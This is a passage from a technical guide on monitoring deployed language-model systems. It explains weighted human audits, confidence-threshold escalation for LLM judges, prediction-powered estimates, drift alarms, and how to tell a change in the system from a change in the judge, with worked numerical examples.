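*Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related method from IBM. The operator links each model decision to a business result, such as a sale or a satisfaction score, and calls in a person when the results decline. The reviewer starts with the transactions that went badly and compares them with successful ones, because a feature shared by most failures may be just as common among the successes.

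### Why flagged outputs alone cannot measure quality

Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read a random 200 outputs from each group and find 60 faults in the flagged sample and 4 in the unflagged one.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Faults found | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Outputs that each review represents | 5 | 45 | |
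| Estimated faults | 300 | 180 | 480 |

The estimated fault rate is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%. Dividing 64 by 400 gives 16%, more than three times as high, because half of the reviews came from the flagged group, which makes up a tenth of the outputs. That group accounts for only 300 of the estimated 480 faults, so reviewers who read all 1,000 flagged outputs would still miss the other 180.

For any number of groups, the estimate is

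estimated faults = Σ Nⱼ × (fⱼ / nⱼ),

where Nⱼ is the number of outputs in group j, nⱼ is the number that people reviewed and fⱼ is the number of faults they found. Dividing by the total number of outputs gives the fault rate. If every output has its own probability pᵢ of review, each fault that reviewers find counts as 1/pᵢ faults:

estimated faults = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the faulty outputs that people reviewed.

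In the example, the review probability pᵢ is 1/5 for flagged outputs and 1/45 for the rest. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulates a similar audit. The audit sets each item's probability from the item's features and three judges' scores, and aims to review about 20% of 10,000 items. The software has to record each probability when it chooses which outputs to review. Every output needs a probability above zero, because no reviewed output can represent one that could never be chosen.

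The estimate of 480 has a standard error of about 93, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 660. About 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where one more fault in the sample would have added 45 to the estimate.

Moving reviews to the unflagged group would make the estimate more precise. The most precise division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here, that is about 107 flagged outputs and 293 unflagged ones. The standard error falls to 84, but reviewers can expect to find about 38 faults instead of 64. A simple random sample of 400 would do worse than Neyman allocation in both respects, with about 19 faults found and a standard error of 105.

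Splitting reviews equally among groups of outputs can also make an estimate much less accurate than a simple random sample would. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions with known answers, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews split equally among the groups, the estimated accuracy had a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Splitting the reviews in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. This was only slightly better than a random sample of 200 that ignored confidence, which would have an error of about 2.8 points by the usual formula.

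The models in that study were often far too confident, by nearly 60 points in the worst case, but the estimates were still almost unbiased. Confidence was used only to sort the answers into groups, and the estimate was valid because answers were drawn at random within each group. Choi and colleagues also work out what the labels establish when the draw can't be assumed to be random. In the example of 10,000 outputs, 400 labels would then establish only that the number of faults is between 64 and 9,664.

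In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of verdicts after weighting. Without weighting, the figure would have been about 77%, because half of the labelled cases were disagreements.

### Review before and after delivery

Holding answers until a reviewer approves them prevents harm but delays customers, so the operator can hold only as many as the reviewers can handle. Review after delivery can lead only to a correction, compensation or a change to the system, but it delays no one, so reviewers can work slowly and the operator can choose answers at random.

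When reviewers stop faulty outputs before delivery, customers receive a lower rate of faults than the system produces. If reviewers in the example held all 1,000 flagged outputs and stopped the 300 faulty ones, customers would receive 9,700 outputs with 180 faults among them, or 1.9%. The system would still produce faults at a rate of 4.8%. An operator looking for drift needs the system's rate, which requires storing the original outputs along with the reviewers' decisions and corrections.

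Netflix has used a language model as a judge to block poor outputs, while people check its judgments. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes online tests in which another language model wrote short explanations of why Netflix was recommending a title. The judge screened hundreds of thousands of these each week. When it rejected one, the writing model could revise it up to three times, and the software dropped any explanation that still failed. More than 75% passed. People rated about 300 explanations a week. When their agreement with the judge falls far enough, this triggers a revision of the judge's criteria, which a person must approve.

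This arrangement suits Netflix because a missing explanation does little damage. A support assistant cannot leave a customer without a reply, so the operator needs a person or a safe standard message as a fallback.

Kong and colleagues also keep a separate collection of labelled examples for testing the judge. The initial collection had roughly 900 examples. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in live traffic, because the team needed enough bad examples to measure how often the judge catches them. They note that results on this collection do not measure the rate of defects in live traffic.

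### "Trust or Escalate"

An operator who escalates uncertain cases has to decide how confident the AI judge must be for its verdict to stand without human review. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024, published at ICLR 2025) presents a way to choose this threshold with a statistical guarantee. The judges in the paper compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer.

"Trust or Escalate" first tests two simple measures of an AI judge's confidence, the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Both overestimated the judge's agreement with people, even for GPT-4. The paper's own method, Simulated Annotators, shows the judge five examples of one annotator's past choices and asks for a verdict on the new case. It repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the probabilities. When the simulated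 annotators disagree, the average is low. On one dataset, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the benefit on that dataset seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, usually 500 human-labeled cases. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It keeps the last threshold before this limit exceeds the rate the operator will accept.

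For example, an operator might tolerate up to 10% disagreement between the judge and people. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and its 90% upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 cases and disagrees on 27. The observed rate of 9% is below 10%, but its upper limit is about 11.5%, so this threshold fails and the procedure stops.

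If λ is the chosen threshold, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases. Here α is the acceptable disagreement rate, and Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%. The guarantee covers the accepted cases as a whole. If most of them are easy questions about deliveries, the judge can meet the target while doing much worse on billing disputes.

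To save money, the researchers used a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judged each case first, GPT-3.5 received the cases on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 received the remainder. Cases that GPT-4 also declined stayed unjudged. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases, the results were these:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases the judges kept | Runs that met the target |
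|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

With a lower target of 80% agreement with people on ChatArena, the judges kept 79.1% of the cases. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. When the researchers left out the confidence limit and set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, only about half of the runs met the target.

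Judges can still decline far more cases than people can review. If a judge decided 63.2% of the support assistant's answers, it would leave 18,400 a day for people. Declined cases are also harder for people to judge. In a sample from ChatArena, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on declined cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases that the judges decided.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

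The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and drift violates this assumption. An update might make the assistant describe store credit as a refund, and the judge might pass those answers with high confidence. The judge would then accept as many cases as before at the same threshold, but more of its verdicts would be wrong.

Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. At every target level, at least 90% of runs still met the target. The change was fairly mild, because the questions came from the same dataset and the judges stayed the same.

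Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested harsher changes on small models that choose from a list of options. They introduced unfamiliar topics, changed how often each option was right, and removed the right option from some lists. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted decisions. With thresholds on the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded this target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With a score that combined several signs of uncertainty, it did so in 3 to 5. The researchers state that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration never covered. When detectors using confidence or embeddings missed a change in how often each option was right, simply counting how often the model chose each option detected it 95–99% of the time.

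*Continual Calibration* (2026), a study of models that receive further training, reports that an old threshold can fail before the model's accuracy drops. Setting a new threshold for each task can fix this, so teams should recalibrate after an update even when accuracy looks normal.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, show how much the share of escalated cases can vary with the task. They used Jev as a cheap first judge and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev escalated 31%, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of its fee. On two new, harder sets, with new thresholds chosen using 100 labelled cases each, Jev escalated 74% of the pairs and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy. If people had reviewed the escalated cases, their workload for the same number of pairs would have more than doubled.

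Labels from the operator's own traffic also help set the threshold. In the same study, using about 100 local labels to set it from a lower confidence limit on accuracy cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%. For some tasks, confidence was not a useful guide at all. Every language model that Li and colleagues tested as a judge of free prose without a reference text performed close to chance but still had high confidence.

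*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which leaves fewer of them unjudged. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses a failure that can occur without any drift. A confidence threshold depends on higher confidence meaning less disagreement with people, but this relation is no longer reliable when a judge chooses among many candidates instead of two. The method first narrows the candidates to a short list that probably contains the one people prefer.

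### Experts who anticipate drift

People who know the business can often predict when answers will go wrong, including at times that statistical tests on past traffic could not identify. For example, a returns manager who knows in October that the shop will extend its return period for Christmas can ask for extra reviews of answers about returns in the week the new rule starts.

*Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal version of this for predictive models. Engineers interview experts from departments such as marketing and write down scenarios that could change the right answers. For each one, they record how likely the event is, how it would change the inputs, how long it would last and, optionally, how to respond. The experts also state how sure they are. For example, an expert who is confident that a campaign will attract customers with an average age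 of 18 might give a normal distribution centred on 18 with a spread of 1.

When the inputs change, software compares how well each scenario explains the recent data with how well the old pattern does. The ratio is called a Bayes factor. For instance, if 20% of questions normally concern billing, an expert might predict 40% after a price rise. If 35 of the next 100 questions concern billing, the data are

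(0.4/0.2)³⁵ × (0.6/0.8)⁶⁵ ≈ 260

times as likely under the price-rise scenario as under the old pattern. The engineer on duty then sees a probable cause beside the alarm. However, a fault that charged customers twice could produce the same increase in billing questions, so the comparison only separates scenarios that predict different patterns. It also can't identify an event that nobody wrote down.

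Leest and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated scenarios. Precise predictions worked best, but inaccurate ones could still lead to the right scenario if the expert had said they were unsure. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) uses human guidance to separate faults from harmless changes in factory data. An expert from a steel factory confirmed its results, which is encouraging but does not show whether such guidance helps the people who answer alarms.

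### Why a random audit has to run beside escalation

In the example of 10,000 outputs, an update might introduce a new kind of fault that the check misses, raising the fault rate among unflagged outputs from 2% to 5%. The check would still flag 1,000 outputs, 30% of them faulty. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs would see no change, although the total number of faults would have risen from 480 to 750. If they also read a random 200 of the unflagged outputs, they would find about 10 faults instead of 4. If the fault rate were still 2%, a sample of that size would contain at least 10 faults less than 1% of the time.

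The random audit also tests the escalation threshold. Escalation depends on the judge's confidence, so people see the verdicts it accepted only if those are selected some other way. If the operator allows 10% disagreement and reviewers disagree with 30 of 200 randomly chosen accepted verdicts (15%), the threshold is probably no longer valid. The operator can then recalibrate it with recent random labels from both accepted and escalated cases, weighting the labels if the two groups had different chances of review.

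It is safer to reserve a fixed number of random reviews in advance. Otherwise, when there are many alarms, the operator may drop random reviews to read flagged outputs instead. The operator would then have no estimate of the fault rate among unflagged outputs at a time when something has probably changed. Random reviews can look wasteful because most find no fault. At a fault rate of 3%, reviewers find nothing wrong with about 97 answers out of 100.

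## Estimating quality from few human labels and many model scores

A random review is useful even when it finds nothing wrong, because it pairs a person's verdict with the judge's verdict on the same output. With a few hundred such pairs, the operator can estimate how far off the judge's average is and correct that average over all the outputs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory of this method and is the source of its name. For simple averages the method is older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

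### Correcting the judge's average

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the formula is

estimated pass rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on a random labelled sample.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers label a random 400 of them. The judge passes 91% of this sample and the reviewers pass 86%, so the judge is five points too lenient and the estimate is 90% − 5% = 85%. This is one point lower than the 86% from the labels alone, because the judge passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of all the outputs, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

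The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. Suppose the 400 labelled outputs divide like this:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 84% | 7% | 91% |
| Judge fails | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Total | 86% | 14% | 100% |

The difference between the two verdicts is −1 for 7% of the outputs, +1 for 2% and zero for the rest. Its variance is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of the human verdicts by themselves is larger, at 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204, and that of the judge's verdicts on all the outputs is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The 95% margins are

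with the judge: 1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.09/10,000) = 3.0 points,

labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.1204/400) = 3.4 points.

Getting down to 3.0 points without the judge would take about 530 labels, so 10,000 judge scores replace roughly 130 human labels, or six and a half hours of work at three minutes a review.

More judge scores would hardly help. Scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin from 2.96 points to 2.90, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labels. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives a formula for dividing a budget between labels and scores. The paper derives it for estimates about one kind of input, but the same algebra works for an overall average:

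scores per label = √(variance of judge's verdicts / variance of differences) × √(cost of a label / cost of a score).

If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a score, the best ratio in this example is about 32 scores per label. An operator who already scores every output to find faults can ignore this ratio.

### What the correction assumes

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the judge's accuracy. A bad judge widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. Their basic version requires the labelled outputs to come from the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. It also requires the judge to be independent of the labels, so the operator can't use labels that helped tune the judge's prompt.

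This makes the method safer under drift than the Rogan-Gladen correction, which reuses error rates from an earlier validation. Suppose that next week a new version of the judge passes 93% of outputs, while the system is unchanged. On 400 newly labeled outputs, the judge passes 94% and people pass 86%, so the estimate is 93% − 8% = 85%, as before. Last week's correction of five points would have given 88%, and the operator would have reported a false improvement. Each period therefore needs its own labels. The operator also can't tell from the estimate whether the judge or the outputs changed, and needs a separate check with stored examples to find out.

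### When the judge makes the estimate worse

When faults are rare, the plain formula can be less precise than using the human labels alone. If 3% of outputs are faulty, the judge that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs disagrees with people on 10.3% of outputs, far more than the 3% that are faulty. With 400 labels and 10,000 scores, the formula's margin of error is 3.1 points, compared with 1.7 points from the labels alone.

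The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The weighted formula is

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the best weight for n labelled outputs and N others:

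λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)).

For the rare-fault judge, λ is about 0.18 and the margin is just under 1.6 points, so the judge now helps slightly. In the main example, λ is 0.67, the estimate is 85.3% and the margin shrinks to 2.8 points. The judge then adds as much precision as about 190 extra labels would, instead of 130. The best λ never makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone, but the operator has to estimate λ and will miss the best value by a little.

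### Why a judge seldom saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve. They measured the saving by the number of labels that would give the same precision without the judge, divided by the number actually used. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, this factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the main example ρ² is 0.33, so the factor is at most 1.5. The estimate from 400 labels and the judge's scores can therefore be no more precise than one from 600 labels alone, however many outputs the judge scores.

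Their main theorem says that the factor is at most 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. The exact conditions are these:

- People and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The labelled outputs are independent random draws from the traffic, and so are the outputs that only the judge scores.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the content of each output.
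- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than people pass the system's outputs (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ pass rate).

The last condition compares the judge's agreement with the system's pass rate, which are different quantities. Dorner and colleagues have in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. For questions with only two possible answers, agreement is the judge's accuracy.

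The best case under these conditions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the judge flags all 200 along with 200 good ones. Both the system and the judge are then wrong 2% of the time. Every unflagged output is good, so the only uncertainty is about the flagged 4%, half of which are faulty. This reduces the variance by a factor of 1.96, from 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the human verdicts alone to 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A judge with the same error rate that missed some faults would reduce the variance less.

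High agreement is no protection, because a judge that passes nearly everything at random can reach it without saving a single label.

A judge can also be nearly useless for measuring a system that is more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions graded against the judge's own answers, and a system that is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Each question that only the system gets right is marked as a mistake, so the better of two such systems gets the lower score. Human labels can correct this, but in this case the judge adds at most an eighth to the value of the labels.

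A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the system's, the factor is at most 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors as the system could make each label worth up to four. In the main example, the judge is wrong on 9% of outputs and the system on 14%, so the factor-of-two theorem doesn't apply and the limit is 3.1. The actual ceiling for that judge was only 1.5, so being more accurate than the system doesn't guarantee a larger saving.

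The experiments were less encouraging than the theory. They used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts helped consistently. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model about five points less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. The factor also rarely exceeded 2 within individual MMLU subjects. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor did so in 6 of the 57.

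These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. Its limit is hardest to escape for operators whose system is already very good, since if 2% of an assistant's outputs are faulty, its judge has to be wrong on fewer than 2% of them. There are two realistic ways to escape the limit. An operator who runs a small, cheap model can pay for a much stronger judge. And some checks are easier than the work they check, such as looking up a refund in the payment ledger.

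The judge is still just as useful for finding faults or holding back bad answers. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a judge reading 50,000 answers detected a one-point rise in faults within a day, because that calculation assumed the judge's error rates were constant. The theorem shows how much is lost without that assumption.

### An alarm built on corrected estimates

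A weekly estimate does not show when a decline is large enough to act on. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn the corrected average into an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use risk, the average loss per output on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the fault rate for pass-or-fail verdicts.

Before deployment, the operator estimates the normal risk from labelled outputs and judge scores, then calculates an upper bound U₀ for it. After deployment, each time step brings a few labelled outputs and a larger number that only the judge scores. The operator updates the running risk, which is the average risk over all the steps since deployment, and calculates a lower bound Lₜ for it. This lower bound is anytime-valid, so it holds at every step together with the stated probability. The operator also chooses a tolerance, the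 increase in risk that is acceptable. The alarm rule is

raise the alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance.

Suppose the upper bound on the fault rate before deployment is 12% and the tolerance is five percentage points. The alarm sounds once the lower bound on the running fault rate exceeds 17%.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds fails, because Lₜ cannot exceed U₀ + tolerance while both bounds hold and the running risk stays within the tolerance. If U₀ fails with probability at most δ₁ and the sequence of lower bounds fails with probability at most δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee requires random labels at every step, and the weight on the judge may depend only on data from earlier steps. It holds regardless of how the inputs shift or how good the judge is.

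Uncertainty about the normal risk permanently makes the alarm less sensitive. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that uses labels alone, puts U₀ 3.9 points above the estimate when there are 1,000 labels and a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. A five-point tolerance then works more like a nine-point one, and labelling more outputs after deployment does not change that. Zhang and colleagues use a more refined bound based on betting, but it still depends on how many outputs the operator labelled before release.

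### The language-model experiments

Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from five public question sets. The known right answers stood in for human labels. Each step supplied one labelled question and 15 questions for which only a second model's answer was available. From step 200, the researchers made the questions harder by keeping only those that a larger model had also got wrong. This is data drift, since the monitored model never changed.

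The true running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the second model's help and at about step 530 from the labels alone. How much the second model helped depended on which model it was and how much weight it received:

| Second model | Average step of alarm, full weight | Average step of alarm, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
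| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the alarm came about 170 steps after the crossing, instead of about 250 with labels alone, which is a useful gain. The weakest model at full weight gave almost no improvement, and even the best combination raised the alarm only after 250 steps of harder questions.

In a similar test on images that became gradually noisier, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method using labels alone raised it at about step 800. A method that used no labels after deployment never raised it.

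For most of these tests, the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is high. An operator who wants a 5% chance will wait longer to detect a harmful change. In a separate test with no harmful change and a target of 15%, the false alarm rate stayed below the target throughout.

### How a running average delays the alarm

Much of the delay comes from the running average itself and would remain even if every output were labeled. Suppose a system works normally for 900 steps and its pass rate then falls by 10 points. After t steps, the running average has fallen by 10 × (t − 900)/t points, so it reaches a tolerance of five points at step 1,800. An operator who knew the true quality of every output would still have to wait 900 steps, and sampling uncertainty adds to that delay.

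In general, if the fall begins after s steps, the crossing comes at step

s × fall / (fall − tolerance).

A 20-point fall after 900 steps crosses the threshold at step 1,200, while a six-point fall takes until step 5,400. The delay grows in proportion to how long the system worked well before the fall. In the language-model experiment, the change came after 200 steps and the threshold was crossed 80 steps later. By the same formula, an equal change after 2,000 steps would have taken 800 more steps to cross it.

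Suppose each of the support assistant's 300 daily labels counts as one step. If the assistant works well for three months and then gets 10 points worse, the running average takes another three months to cross a five-point tolerance. A separate estimate for each day, with 300 labels and the judge from the main example, has a margin of about 3.4 points, so it would probably show the fall within a day or two.

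Zhang and colleagues chose the running average to detect lasting degradation rather than momentary dips. It suits an operator who has promised that no more than a certain share of all answers since launch will be faulty, but it is a poor alarm for drift in a system that has been running for months.

The simplest repair is to restart the average. If it restarts every 30 days, a 10-point fall pushes the average past a five-point tolerance within 15 days. A fall in the first half of a period does so before the period ends, and one in the second half does so as soon as the next period begins. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 1% per period, twelve periods a year give at most a 12% chance of a false alarm. Each period also starts with no labels, so the bounds are wide at first. Another option is to combine corrected estimates with tests that keep opening new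 bets, like those described earlier for format failures. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Csillag and colleagues that uses prediction-powered inference in this way to detect changes.

### Labelling at a constant rate or where the judge is unsure

All these calculations give every output the same chance of getting a human label, but labelling outputs on which the judge is almost certainly right seems wasteful. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès propose using the same labelling budget mostly on outputs where the judge is unsure. Each labelled difference is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in any audit with unequal probabilities, so the estimate remains unbiased.

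Ideally, an output's chance of being labeled is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of output (the square root of the expected squared error). Nobody knows those errors in advance, so the method estimates them from past labels. If it wrongly treats an output as safe and gives it a 0.2% chance of selection, a single error there counts as 500 errors. To guard against this, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule half and half with a constant selection rate.

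How much this can gain or lose depends on whether the judge's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose the judge is confident about 90% of outputs and wrong on 1% of them, and unsure about the other 10% and wrong on 40% of them. If people can label 4% of all outputs, the ideal rule is to have them label about 2.6% of the confident outputs and 16.5% of the unsure ones. The table compares this rule with labeling at a constant rate, and shows how the same rates would perform if the judge's error rate were the same in both groups. It ignores the small uncertainty in the judge's own average.

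| Labelling rule | Labels needed if confidence is informative | Labels needed if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 100 | 100 |
| Fully adaptive | 48 | 140 |
| Half adaptive, half constant | 54 | 113 |

So adaptive labelling could halve the labelling work for an operator if the judge's uncertainty reliably indicates where it is likely to be wrong. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is hard to achieve. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same post-election survey data and changed only the mixture. A constant rate gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mixture. On two more real datasets and an artificial one, the constant rate again did about as well or better.

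Sfyraki and Wang then designed a rule that learns from past errors how often to ask for labels, without looking at the current item. They proved that it settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows. In 50 trials on each of four datasets, including human ratings of politeness and of wines, its intervals were about as wide as those of the half-and-half mixture. Both methods had narrower intervals than a baseline labelled "uniform sampling", but that baseline kept its prediction model fixed, while the other two retrained theirs as labels came in. Retraining, rather than adaptive labelling, probably explains the difference, since a nearly constant rate with retraining did as well as the adaptive rule.

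The proof covers only rules that ignore the current item, so it doesn't rule out a gain from looking at the item. The evidence against such a gain is that none appeared on four datasets. Research on better rules continues. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) fits a flexible curve from uncertainty to the chance of a label, whereas earlier methods made the two proportional. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) can update its predictions and its choice of what to label after every new label. Its experiments still mix in uniform sampling so that every output keeps some chance of selection.

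A stronger reason to prefer a constant rate for monitoring is that an adaptive rule learns from the judge's past errors, and an update to the system can introduce faults that the judge passes with full confidence. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs had such a fault, reviewers would see about four of them at a constant rate of 4%, and two or three at the adaptive rates in the example. Sfyraki and Wang assume that the inputs and the right answers follow a fixed pattern, so none of their results test drift. Until the operator has records showing that the judge's errors cluster where its confidence is low, the constant rate is the safer default, and it is also much easier to run.

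## Telling a change in the system from a change in the judge

Fresh human labels keep the estimated pass rate accurate when the judge changes, but they don't show what changed. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the support assistant's answers in May and 84% in July. Either the answers got worse or the judge got stricter. A steady score can also hide changes. If the answers get six points worse while the judge becomes six points more lenient, the score stays the same, so nobody investigates.

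An operator who stored the May answers can separate the two causes by having the July judge score them. If the July judge passes 85% of them, the change of judge accounts for five points of the fall (from 90% to 85% on the same answers) and the change in the assistant for one point (from 85% to 84% with the same judge). If the supplier still offers the old judge, the operator can instead have it score the July answers. The two methods can split the fall differently, because a new judge may be stricter about only some kinds of answer.

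Judge drift can come from a new model version, an edited scoring prompt or a different scoring procedure.

### How far scores move when the judge changes

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Two Gemini versions differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Chance variation was small by comparison, since rerunning a model on the main sample of 24 papers changed its verdict on at most five. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions get in.

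The stricter version may have been more thorough. After the wording of the reviews was made neutral, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found that the text supported similar shares of them (83% and 87%). An operator who switched judges might therefore see scores fall sharply because the new judge finds more real faults, even though the outputs have not changed.

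A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five version changes on 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. Three changes lowered the average score and two raised it, by 19 to 133 points. The largest fall came between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that used this judge to track its students through that change would have seen a large fall in their scores even if their writing had stayed the same.

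They are not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audited eight judges from two model families. It found a robust gain only in the step from the smallest Qwen model to the next size, according to the summary in Zhang and Yang (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*.

A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure how strict it is. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the most lenient and the most severe differed by 219 points.

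A change in procedure may also be mistaken for a change in the model. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), an AI examiner gave the top grade to 20 of 40 students, but a judge from another model family gave it to only two after reading the same transcripts. The researchers then regraded the transcripts with the original model and found that the procedure explained the difference. The deployed examiner had built up its grade turn by turn, while the models used for regrading read the whole transcript at once. Anchors therefore have to go through exactly the same scoring procedure as live outputs.

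### Li's two tests

Li proposes a way to separate the two kinds of drift continuously, using an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of outputs with stored human labels. In the main version of the method:

1. A cheap judge scores every output from 0 to 1 on several criteria, such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A strong judge scores a random 30% of the outputs.
3. The main test combines both sets of scores by prediction-powered inference, with the strong judge in place of human reviewers. It raises an alarm if quality on any criterion, within any topic, appears to have fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level.
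4. After every fifth output, the current strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. The anchor test raises an alarm if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has moved in either direction.
5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and gives a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge".

Both tests are anytime-valid, and each has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The main test treats topics separately. In Li's trials with a mild fault confined to one topic, a test that pooled the topics never detected the fault, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs.

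If only the anchor test raises an alarm, the verdict is "judge". If the main test raises one, the software waits for a set number of further outputs, called the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor test has raised an alarm by the end of the window, and "system" if it hasn't. For example, with a window of 300, if the main test raises an alarm at output 700, the verdict at output 1,000 is "system" unless the anchor test has also raised an alarm by then.

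The anchor test depends only on stored outputs, stored labels and the current judge, so a change in the system cannot move the anchor scores. Any anchor alarm during a change such as a bad prompt edit or a wave of harder questions is therefore false.

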